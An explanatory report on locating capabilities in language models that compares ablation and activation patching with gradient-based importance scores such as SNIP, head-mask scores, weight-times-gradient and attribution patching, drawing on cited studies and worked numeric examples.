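# Gradient-based importance scores and hidden-representation change as ways of locating capabilities in language models

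## What it means to locate a capability in a language model

Locating a capability in a language model means identifying the internal parts that the model's performance on a type of task depends on. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by analyzing its internal computation. Researchers locate capabilities to understand how a model arrives at an answer, to make it smaller without losing an ability, to remove an ability that could do harm, or to see what further training has changed.

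The direct way to locate a capability is to disable or alter one part of the model at a time and record how the output changes. Large models have too many parts to test this way, so researchers often rank the parts first by an importance score, which takes less computation. Some importance scores use gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a part changed. Others measure how much the model's internal vectors change when a researcher switches off a part, when the prompt changes, between layers, or during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. All these scores are substitutes for the direct method, so judging them requires a clear understanding of what that method measures.

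### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, the vector has 768 entries. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each token position, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

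Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block, which most researchers call the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the two updates in layer *l* as

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + h^{l}_{\text{attn}}(x^{l})$$

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + h^{l}_{\text{ffn}}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

where *x* is the residual stream and each *h* is the output of a block. The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block, as interpretability work often does for simplicity.

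The attention block moves information between token positions. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and its output is the sum of theirs. This makes a head convenient to study because a researcher can remove its vector from the sum and leave the rest of the layer unchanged. The MLP works on each position separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron has two weight vectors. The first determines how strongly the neuron activates on a given input, and the second gives the direction it adds to the stream in proportion to that activation. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities for the next token.

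In this report, a component is any part of the model that a researcher can score separately: a layer, an attention head, a neuron, a single weight, or a connection between two parts. A hidden representation is the vector of activations at a given layer and token position, usually taken from the residual stream.

### From a capability to a number

Researchers need to measure a capability such as arithmetic before they can correlate it with an attention head, so they replace it with a set of test examples and a metric, a single number computed from the model's output. The best-known case is indirect object identification, a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model receives a sentence that first mentions Mary and John together and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". It should continue with "Mary". Wang and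 colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main metric was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one.

Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small's mean logit difference was 3.56, and the right name scored above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of about 3.5 means odds of roughly 33 to 1 between the two names, since e^3.5 ≈ 33, according to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to continuations that are not names from the sentence. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the task, presumably because it counts an answer as correct only when the right name scores above every other token in the vocabulary. How well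 GPT-2 small appears to perform this task therefore depends heavily on the metric.

The way researchers measure a capability affects which components look important, as well as the overall score. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from two models of about eight billion parameters, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. They compared two scoring methods using the same models, questions and removed layers. When they scored the models by the likelihood of the answer options, only removing the earliest layers hurt performance much. When the models had to write out an answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops.

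Metrics can also disagree about the effect of removing attention heads. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) removed nine heads from Pythia 1B, a small open model, and tested it on 2,000 stretches of natural text. Loss, which measures how improbable the model found the actual next token, rose by only 0.05, but accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1% and the correct token's logit fell by 3.0. Xu takes the gap as a sign that later layers partly rebuild what the nine heads supplied. A simpler reading of the logit figure is that the competing logits fell by about as much, since loss depends on the correct token's logit relative to all the others and it hardly changed. That doesn't explain the fall in accuracy, which someone measuring only loss would have missed.

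Much of the disagreement between metrics arises because components add roughly linearly to the logits through the residual stream, while probability and accuracy are curved or stepped functions of the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, while accuracy doesn't change until the right answer ranks first. They prefer the logit difference for exploratory work, but advise looking at the individual logits as well, because an intervention that damages the model indiscriminately can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement.

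### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution and leaves the rest of the model in place. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy, perhaps because zero is arbitrary and later components may rely on the output's usual average as a constant offset. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. The information this removes depends on the reference set. Their reference sentences used the same templates as the test sentences but had three unrelated names each, so the average kept the grammar and lost the information that one name occurs twice.

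Activation patching is more selective. It needs a matched pair of prompts, a clean one that contains the information the task requires and a corrupted one in which that information is missing or different. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure as three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in") and save its activations.
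2. Run it on the corrupted prompt ("The Colosseum is in") and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved value from the clean run.

If the third run moves the output from "Rome" back towards "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Researchers usually divide the recovered logit difference by the full gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no effect, 1 means complete recovery, and results can be compared across prompts.

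A patch can only reveal components that respond differently to the two prompts, so the results depend on how the prompt is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the subject ("John gave") in the indirect-object task, they detected at most one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. The choice of metric also mattered. Some heads in GPT-2 small reduce the model's preference for the right name, and measuring probability missed one of them because the right name's average probability in the corrupted runs was already only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The logit difference, which has no lower bound, detected the head.

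Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give a reason these interventions disagree. Replacing a component's value can hurt performance by deletion, which removes information about the input, or by what they call spoofing, which gives later layers misleading information or a combination that never occurred in training. Only deletion bears on the component's importance. They ranked every head and MLP block of GPT-2 small by importance on the indirect-object task, using several ablation methods, and compared each ranking with the one from patching in activations from a prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for their own method, which searches for the constant that does the least damage. For the median component, this constant did only 11.1% of the harm that zero ablation did, so by their argument most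 of the apparent importance under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement.

In spite of this, ablation and patching are the reference against which researchers judge cheaper scores, because they report what the altered model in fact does. The single-component effect is the change in the metric, measured by running the model, when one component alone is ablated or patched. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, for a component *o* with replacement value *õ* and a metric *F*,

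$$\Delta F(o) = F(\text{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

where "do" marks a value that the researcher has imposed. A gradient score is an attempt to predict this number. The number belongs to a particular replacement value, dataset and metric, however, and a score that predicts one version of it well may predict another badly. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small and reasonable-looking changes in how one ablates often lead to significantly different verdicts on the same set of components.

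### Necessary and sufficient parts

A component is necessary for a capability if performance drops when it is removed. A set of components is sufficient if performance survives when only that set is intact. Neither property implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that depends on two earlier ones, A and B. If C needs both, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not bring it back, because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, corrupting A alone changes nothing, but restoring A in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. A researcher who only corrupts components or only restores them will therefore miss A in one of these two arrangements. Real transformers contain both, including heads that take over when another head is disabled.

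A component can be sufficient in this narrow sense without performing the task alone. Patching in a late component's clean activation may restore the right answer, but that activation already depends on what every earlier component computed in the clean run. A necessary component also need not be specific to the task. Zhang and Nanda note that altering the first MLP layer of GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task, so the layer is necessary for identifying indirect objects and for nearly everything else.

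Stronger claims are about circuits, which are subsets of components that together account for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for one task and tested it against three criteria. Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform the task about as well as the full model when everything outside it is ablated. Completeness requires it to include everything the model uses for the task, and minimality requires it to contain nothing irrelevant. Their circuit did clearly better than a naive alternative but failed the hardest versions of the tests.

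### The cost of measuring, and the slope as a shortcut

Patching each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 100 prompt pairs takes 14,400 patched runs, plus 200 ordinary ones. Doing the same for its 36,864 neurons takes about 3.7 million patched runs. The number of patched runs grows in proportion to the number of components, and GPT-2 small is tiny by today's standards.

A gradient avoids most of these runs. It is a slope: the rate at which the metric changes when a number inside the model changes slightly. If a patch would change the activation *o* by Δ*o*, the first-order Taylor estimate of the result is

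$$F(o + \Delta o) \approx F(o) + \nabla_{o}F \cdot \Delta o$$

that is, the old value plus slope times distance. With a metric of 3, a slope of 0.5 and a patch that lowers the activation by 2, the estimate is 2. One backward pass through the network, the same procedure that training uses, yields the slopes for all components at once, and attribution patching applies them to the activation differences between a clean and a corrupted prompt.

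One objection to gradient-based scores is that a gradient describes the metric only near an activation's current value, while ablation and patching can move the activation far from it. Li and Janson reject gradients as a measure of overall importance for this reason. Zhang and colleagues treat them only as a quick ranking to do before the actual interventions. There is some evidence that they are useful for more than this initial ranking. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that attribution methods were among the best at finding circuits, along with methods that learn by optimisation which components to keep.

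### Where is the capability?

Locating a capability in a language model can mean finding the parts the model needs when it runs, the parts that training changed, or the weights that store the ability. Researchers often switch between these meanings, which can lead to different answers.

Ablation and patching identify what a model needs when it runs. Finding what training changed requires comparing two versions of the model. A component can be essential without having changed, if fine-tuning put an existing head to new use. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained versions of one transformer on short logic proofs and found a case in which what training changed was related to what the model needed. The versions that gained most from reinforcement learning on proofs with several rules also had the largest share of components that served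 those proofs and not the single-rule ones. Ablating these components lowered accuracy on the multi-rule proofs and had little effect on the single-rule ones. The comparison between versions was fragile, however. Two versions appeared to share most of their top ten heads, but the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

Where a model stores a fact is a separate question from which activations carry it during a run. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they used a form of patching to find the layers whose activations carry it, then rewrote the fact by editing the weights of one layer at a time. Edits did not work best at the layers that patching picked out, as they should have if the facts were stored in those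 layers' weights. After accounting for which layer was edited, the patching result explained a further 0.1% of the variation in the edits' success, and at most 3.2% across other editing methods and goals. Edits succeeded at almost any layer, including layers where patching found little trace of the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They conclude that where information travels during a run is a poor guide to which weights to change, but not that patching was wrong about where it travels.

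## Gradient scores for weights and attention heads

The simplest gradient scores come from pruning, the removal of weights or larger parts from a network to make it smaller. They estimate how the loss would change if a part were set to zero. Because the replacement value is always zero, these scores require only one set of examples, without the contrasting prompts used in attribution patching. To locate a capability, researchers compute the scores on examples of a task that requires it.

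### From zeroing a weight to weight times gradient

Let *w* be a weight, *g* the gradient of the loss *L* with respect to it, and *H* the second derivative, which measures how fast the gradient itself changes. Setting the weight to zero moves it by −*w*, so the second-order Taylor estimate of the effect is

$$L(0) - L(w) \approx -wg + \tfrac{1}{2}w^{2}H$$

Pruning methods often keep only one of the two terms. *Optimal Brain Damage* (LeCun, Denker and Solla, around 1990) keeps the second, because the gradient on the training data is close to zero once training has finished. Keeping the first gives the weight-times-gradient score, |*wg*|, which is more practical for work on capabilities. One backward pass computes *g* for every weight, and the gradient on one task's examples need not be close to zero even when the gradient on the full training data is.

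Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, reached the same product by another route. They gave every weight a multiplier *c*, equal to 1 when the connection is present and 0 when it is absent. Testing each multiplier directly would take one pass over the data per weight, so they let *c* vary continuously and took the derivative at *c* = 1. By the chain rule,

$$\left.\frac{\partial L(c \odot w)}{\partial c_j}\right|_{c=1} = w_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}$$

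This derivative measures the effect of changing a weight by a small percentage, whereas *g* measures the effect of adding a small fixed amount to it. Lee and colleagues applied the score to untrained networks and kept connections with large derivatives, positive or negative, reasoning that training would need them.

Researchers now apply SNIP to trained models, often in safety work. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) computes the SNIP score on harmful examples for every weight in a model's linear layers. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) describes a repair for vision-language models that became less safe after pruning. To find removed neurons that are critical for safety, the repair uses SNIP as one of three scores, computed separately on safety data and on ordinary data.

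The first-order estimate has been accurate where researchers could check it. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) ranked the filters of image classifiers by the estimated squared change in loss from removing each one, and compared this ranking with one based on actual removal. The rank correlation exceeded 0.93, and the second-order version was only slightly more accurate. But the result is weak evidence about single weights in a language model, because it comes from image models and a filter contains many weights.

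### Gradient size and Fisher information

Many researchers leave out the multiplication and rank weights by the size of the gradient alone. In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe the mean absolute gradient over a set of examples as the prevailing way to find the weights that matter for a task. *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning* (2026) uses a variant that doesn't require correct answers, because it differentiates the length of the output logit vector instead of the loss. The goal is to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B on mathematics without losing the model's ability to program in Python.

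A third option is the squared gradient, averaged over examples. With a negative log-likelihood loss, which language models use, this average estimates the weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix. That entry measures how much the model's predicted probabilities shift when the weight changes. Elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method for learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, uses this estimate to decide which weights to hold in place.

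Two invented weights show how far these scores can disagree:

| Weight | Gradient | Gradient size | Squared gradient | Weight times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

The small weight ranks first by gradient size and by squared gradient because the loss is very sensitive to it. The large weight ranks first by weight times gradient because removing it changes its value by 2, while removing the small weight changes its value by only 0.1. Weight times gradient is the better score for predicting the effect of ablation.

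The product can still be badly wrong for large weights, since the second-order term it leaves out grows with the square of the weight. Suppose *H* is 0.5 for both weights in the table. Including that term changes the estimated effect of removing the small weight only slightly, from −0.5 to −0.4975. For the large weight, the estimate changes from −0.8 to 0.2, so removal is now predicted to raise the loss instead of lowering it.

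Another weakness of gradient size is that it depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a head's value matrix by 10 and dividing its output matrix by 10 leaves the head's output unchanged. But the gradients on the output matrix become ten times as large and those on the value matrix a tenth as large, so a ranking by gradient size changes. The product *wg* stays the same for every weight.

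The squared gradient shares this weakness, but multiplying it by *w*² removes the problem and gives something close to the *Optimal Brain Damage* score. The two are close because Fisher information equals the average of *H* when the answers follow the model's own predicted probabilities. Squaring also makes examples with large gradients count for more. A gradient of 10 on one example in a hundred, and zero on the rest, has a mean absolute value of 0.1 and a mean square of 1, while a steady gradient of 0.5 has a mean absolute value of 0.5 and a mean square of 0.25. A researcher interested in a rarely used ability may therefore prefer squares, at the risk of ranking weights by a few odd examples.

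### The head-mask score

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the multiplier idea to attention heads. They multiplied each head's output *A*<sub>h</sub> by a mask ξ<sub>h</sub> that is normally 1, and scored the head by the average absolute gradient with respect to the mask:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|A_h(x)^{\top}\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial A_h(x)}\right|$$

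The two forms are equal because lowering the mask by 1% shrinks every entry of the head's output by 1%, which changes the loss by 1% of the sum, over all entries, of the entry times its gradient. If a head outputs the vector (2, −1) and the gradient there is (0.3, 0.5), the sum is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The head gets a low score even though the loss is sensitive to both entries, because the effects of removing them nearly cancel.

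The head score also follows from the weight score. A head's output is linear in its output matrix, so summing *wg* over that matrix gives the same number on each example. The same product can score other internal quantities, and Zhang and colleagues list recent studies that apply gradient scores to token embeddings, neurons and whole blocks as well as heads.

Michel and colleagues tested the score on a translation model and on BERT, an early language model that they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads first, they could take out about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance noticeably suffered. This worked better than ordering the heads by the measured effect of ablating each one alone. But of the 96 heads in one part of the translation model, only eight had a statistically significant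 effect when ablated, and removing four of those improved the translations. An order based on such small differences is partly noise. Pruning also removes many heads together, while these ablations removed one at a time. The result therefore doesn't show that the gradient measures single-head effects better than ablation does.

They also divided each score by the norm of all the scores in its layer. A head's rank then depends on the other heads in its layer, and a head in an unimportant layer can rank as high as one in a crucial layer. This step is probably best left out when the goal is to locate a capability rather than to shrink a model.

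The score is still used for pruning. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) combines it with the entropy of each head's attention, which measures how widely the head spreads its attention over the tokens. The paper adds entropy because two heads with very different attention patterns can have similar gradient scores if their outputs are similar.

### Averaging over examples

A score for a capability has to combine many examples, and taking absolute values before averaging can change the ranking. Suppose removing head A would change the loss on four examples by +3, −3, +2 and −2, and removing head B would change it by +1 on each. Head B ranks higher by average signed change (1 versus 0), but head A ranks higher by average absolute change (2.5 versus 1).

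Michel and colleagues call the absolute value crucial because without it, large positive and negative contributions from different examples would cancel. Averaging the absolute values estimates how much the loss on a typical example would change in either direction, whereas taking the absolute value of the average estimates how much the average loss would change, which is what ablation experiments usually measure. If a head helps on half the examples and hurts on the other half, it affects the model's behaviour, but ablating it may leave the model's overall score unchanged.

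Summing before taking absolute values is also more convenient, because an ordinary backward pass on a batch returns gradients already combined over the examples, while absolute values for single examples take separate passes or special code. Methods that square or take absolute values after each batch fall in between, and their scores depend on the batch size. *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (Kum, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sums the gradients within each programming language, takes the absolute value of weight times gradient, and then adds the results across languages. If the four examples above came from two languages, the first head would score 0 if one language had +3 and −3 and the other had +2 and −2, but 10 if one had +3 and +2 and the other had −3 and −2.

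Adding up scores over the weights in a component causes the same cancellation. Molchanov and colleagues compared squaring the sum of *wg* over a group with summing the squares. Squaring the sum gives the correct first-order estimate for removing the whole group, but they found that it correlated very poorly with true importance when the group was large, because average gradients approach zero at the end of training. Summing the squares avoids this problem but ignores the possibility that the weights' effects really do cancel.

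### Weights whose removal breaks the whole model

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, returned to weight times gradient and kept its sign. Their score, WAG, is −*wg*, the first-order estimate of the change in loss from setting the weight to zero. It is the SNIP score apart from the sign and a normalising constant. They prove that WAG equals minus the gradient of the loss with respect to log |*w*|. So, among all small percentage changes to the weights of a given total size, the one that raises the loss fastest changes each weight by a percentage proportional to its score.

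Datta and colleagues zeroed the weights with the highest or lowest WAG in three models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, then tested the models on programming, mathematics and common sense. In LLaMA3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, brought performance on most of the tests close to zero. Selecting weights by weight alone or gradient alone did much less damage. Qwen3-4B repeated the name "Greg" endlessly when given a word problem about a boy with that name after 8,000 weights selected by the size of WAG were zeroed, but it solved the problem when the same number were selected by either of the simpler criteria.

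The experiment confirms that the product finds weights that both of its factors miss. However, the weights with the lowest WAG have negative scores, so zeroing them should have reduced the loss according to the first-order estimate, but it wrecked the models too. Either zeroing these weights is too large a change for the estimate to be accurate, or the weights interact when many are zeroed at once. A large score of either sign seems to mark a weight that the model cannot do without, and the sign is much less informative.

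Most of the high-scoring weights lay in the last layers, whichever task supplied the examples, which makes it hard to use their position to locate a particular capability. The model's endless repetition also suggests that it lost more than arithmetic. It probably needs the weights with the very highest scores to write any text at all.

Averages over whole layers were more specific to the task, and Datta and colleagues used layer-level counts to choose where to edit facts. They used a small set of facts to pick the MLP layer with the most high-scoring weights, tested edits to that layer on other facts, and compared the results with those from editing a layer chosen by a causal method. Their overall measure of editing quality was 3.38% higher on average, but not in every case. It rose from 0.751 to 0.810 for Gemma3-12B on one dataset and fell from 0.814 to 0.803 for LLaMA3.2-3B on another.

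### Separating a capability from general language use

If the highest-scoring weights are ones that every task needs, ranking weights on task data alone will not identify those specific to the task. The usual remedy is to compute the scores on both task data and ordinary text, then discard the weights that rank high on both. *Math Neurosurgery* (2024) introduced a version of this method for mathematical reasoning that computes scores from forward passes instead of gradients.

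Kum and colleagues scored every weight in a model's layers by weight times gradient, once on code in ten programming languages and once on Wikipedia articles in six natural languages. They selected the weights that were in the top fraction *k* of the code ranking but not in the top *k* of the Wikipedia ranking. They excluded Python from the code because HumanEval, their test of coding ability, consists of Python problems. As a control, they zeroed other weights, matched to the selected ones in size and in number per matrix.

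With *k* at 0.5%, the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

| Test | Intact model | Selected weights zeroed | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), % | 62.8 | 0.0 | 59.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), % | 81.5 | 18.0 | 74.5 |
| HellaSwag (common sense), % | 78.6 | 68.4 | 77.8 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 8.29 | 15.25 | 9.43 |

Coding ability disappeared, and the control shows that neither the number of weights nor their size accounts for it. The mathematics score also fell by more than three quarters, and perplexity on ordinary text nearly doubled, so the weights are necessary for programming but not specific to it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the mathematics score fell much less, from 68.5% to 55.5%, while the control scored 63.5%.

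The choice of comparison text may explain part of the damage to mathematics. Wikipedia articles contain little step-by-step calculation, so weights that programming and arithmetic share could rank high on code, rank low on Wikipedia and remain after the subtraction. Isolating weights specific to code would require subtracting mathematics as well. The cut-off is also crude, because at *k* = 0.5% the procedure discards the top-ranked code weight if it barely makes the top 0.5% on Wikipedia, but keeps a weight that barely makes the code list and just misses the Wikipedia list.

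Kum and colleagues also repeated the selection after compressing the models or fine-tuning them with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. The lists often changed substantially, but zeroing the originally selected weights still eliminated coding ability, or nearly did, in almost all cases. A weight can therefore drop off the list and remain important, so the exact list is less reliable than the effect of removing the weights as a group.

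### Weights that carry what training added

All these scores compare a component with zero, so they help show what a finished model needs. To find the weights that gave a model a new ability, researchers can instead compare the model with its version from before the training. Yang and colleagues did this with reasoning models, adding only some of the weight changes from reasoning training to the base model. Their results go against the usual practice of looking for large gradients. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the changes for the 10% of weights with the smallest gradients gave a score of 83.18 on GSM8K. Adding the changes for the weights with the largest gradients made the model collapse.

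Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is mainly in low-gradient weights. A simpler explanation is that changing weights with small gradients does little to a model, so the base model kept the arithmetic it already had. A merging experiment gives their conclusion some support. They combined a safety-trained model with a reasoning model, taking only low-gradient changes from the reasoning model. The merged model scored 33.3% on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, compared with 13.3% for the safety-trained model and 60.0% for the reasoning model. Those changes evidently included something useful for reasoning. Small gradients may also just mean that the reasoning model already fits the reasoning examples well, in which case gradient size would be a poor guide to where the ability is.

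In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same prompt and copy one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model. If the base model's internal behavior then becomes more like the tuned model's, the copied weights carry part of what the tuning added.

Measuring how closely a model resembles the tuned one requires a metric. Sun and colleagues ran the tuned model on prompts with and without an instruction, such as to answer in capital letters, and averaged the difference between the residual streams at one layer to get a direction associated with following the instruction. The metric *F* is the similarity between the residual stream and that direction, and *G* is the gap in *F* between the two models. A component's score is the share of *G* that its weights restore.

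Patching every component in turn is slow, so they also derived a gradient approximation. If tuning changed weight *p* by Δθ<sub>p</sub>, the estimate for a component *c* on one prompt is

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{p \in c}\Delta\theta_p\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_p}$$

with the gradient taken in the base model. This is weight times gradient with a different destination. Setting Δθ to −*w* would turn it back into an estimate of removal. Sun and colleagues compared it with exact patching in three Llama models, averaging over six instructions:

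| Model | Top 20 heads shared | Time for heads, exact and approximate | Top 1,000 neurons shared | Time for neurons, exact and approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.0% | 385 s, 4 s | 80.1% | 25 hours, 6 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 1,100 s, 5 s | 53.3% | 5.6 days, 5 s |
| Llama-2-13B | 66.0% | 3,097 s, 16 s | 49.0% | 20 days, 28 s |

Choosing heads at random would produce an overlap of only a few per cent, so the approximation is informative, but it misses about a third of the true top 20. For neurons, the approximation gets worse in the larger models, where exact patching takes the most compute. Sun and colleagues therefore use the approximation to shortlist candidates and confirm the leading ones by exact patching.

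Sun and colleagues mainly argue that a component can be important at run time without storing the capability. They compared copying weights from the tuned model into the base model with copying activations. On the capital-letters instruction, copying activations singled out attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed more to neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the highest-ranked heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. They infer that the neurons' weights produce the signal and that the heads collect it and pass it on. The neurons they traced as feeding the top 20 heads overlapped by about 35% on average with those that weight patching had found.

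This fits the earlier finding by Hase and colleagues that the layers where information travels are a poor guide to which weights to edit. The procedure may partly explain the contrast between heads and neurons, though. For a neuron, Sun and colleagues copied all its weights. For a head, they copied only the query and output matrices, because several heads can share the key and value matrices in these models, so any change that tuning made to the key and value matrices could not add to the head's measured effect. They also restricted the study to six instructions for which the direction in the residual stream worked reliably. The method can only find differences between two models. If the base model already has an ability and tuning does not change the weights behind it, Δθ is zero and so is the score, however much the ability depends on those weights.

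## Estimating the effect of a patch from one gradient

Pruning scores compare a component's current value with zero, whereas attribution patching compares it with the component's value on a second prompt, and so estimates the result of activation patching. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* proposed it as a quick way to choose which activation patches to run when a model has too many components to test them all.

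### The procedure

For one clean and one corrupted prompt, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the activation of every component.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store the activations again.
3. Compute the metric in one of the two runs, and use a backward pass to get its gradient with respect to every activation. The weights stay fixed.
4. For each component, subtract one activation from the other, multiply the difference by the gradient entry by entry, and add up the products.

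The direction of the patch determines which run supplies the gradient. Suppose a patch copies an activation from a source run into a host run. The score is the slope-times-distance term of the first-order Taylor estimate, which starts from the activation's value in the host run, so the gradient has to come from that run. Nanda copies clean activations into the corrupted run and therefore takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, copy corrupted activations into the clean run and take it on the clean prompt:

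$$\text{score}(o) = (o_{\text{corrupted}} - o_{\text{clean}})\cdot\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial o}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

If the metric were exactly linear in the activations, the two versions would give scores of the same size with opposite signs. In real models the gradient differs between the two prompts. It can be close to zero at the host value even when the patch has a large effect, a problem known as saturation.

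Two invented heads with two-entry outputs show how the score works:

| Head | Change in activation | Gradient | Size of change | Size of gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.8, 0.5) | (2, −1) | 0.94 | 2.24 | −2.1 |
| B | (3, 0) | (0.1, 4) | 3.00 | 4.00 | 0.3 |

For head A, the sum is (−0.8 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) = −2.1. If the metric is the logit difference, corrupting head A should lower it by about 2.1, and corrupting head B should raise it by 0.3. Head B would rank first by distance moved or by gradient size, but its estimated effect is smaller because nearly all of its gradient is in the second entry, which did not change.

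### Cost

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, regardless of the number of components. Estimating the effect of patching every neuron in GPT-2 small on 100 prompt pairs therefore takes 200 forward and 100 backward passes, instead of 3.7 million patched runs.

The estimate saves more compute when researchers score each token position separately. In Nanda's example, GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the estimate takes about as much as four runs, or 30,000 times less. Nanda admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a researcher could patch each head at all positions together and then test separate positions only for the heads that mattered. Even that shortcut may take too many runs in larger models.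 Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Scores within a layer can also be added. An attention block's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score over a whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Adding scores across layers does not work. If a head in layer 7 feeds one in layer 8, part of the later head's change results from the earlier head's change, and adding their scores counts that part twice.

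Kramár and colleagues use the scores as a filter, actually patching each component in turn from the top of the ranking. This reveals components that scored too high, but a component that scored far too low is never tested. They therefore judge a method by how many forward passes it takes to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching clearly beat the alternatives they tried, such as patching random subsets of components.

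The estimated ranking is still only roughly right. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compares it with the ranking of attention heads from real patching, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B on a factual task. On indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small, the estimated top 20 heads included 19 of the true top 20. The missing head ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small.

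### Scoring connections between components

A component's score does not show where its output has its effect. Edge attribution patching scores the connections, or edges, between components. Nanda outlined the idea, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, made it into a method for finding circuits. For an edge from an earlier component *u* to a later component *v*, the score is

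$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (u_{\text{corrupted}} - u_{\text{clean}})\cdot\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial v_{\text{in}}}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

where *u* stands for the earlier component's output and *v*<sub>in</sub> for the later component's input. The gradient covers only effects that pass through *v*. An attention head has separate query, key and value inputs, so each earlier component has three edges to it.

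Suppose head A's score of −2.1 is the sum of −1.8 through one later head, −0.5 through another, and +0.2 directly to the output. The component score alone would not show the main route or the small opposing effect.

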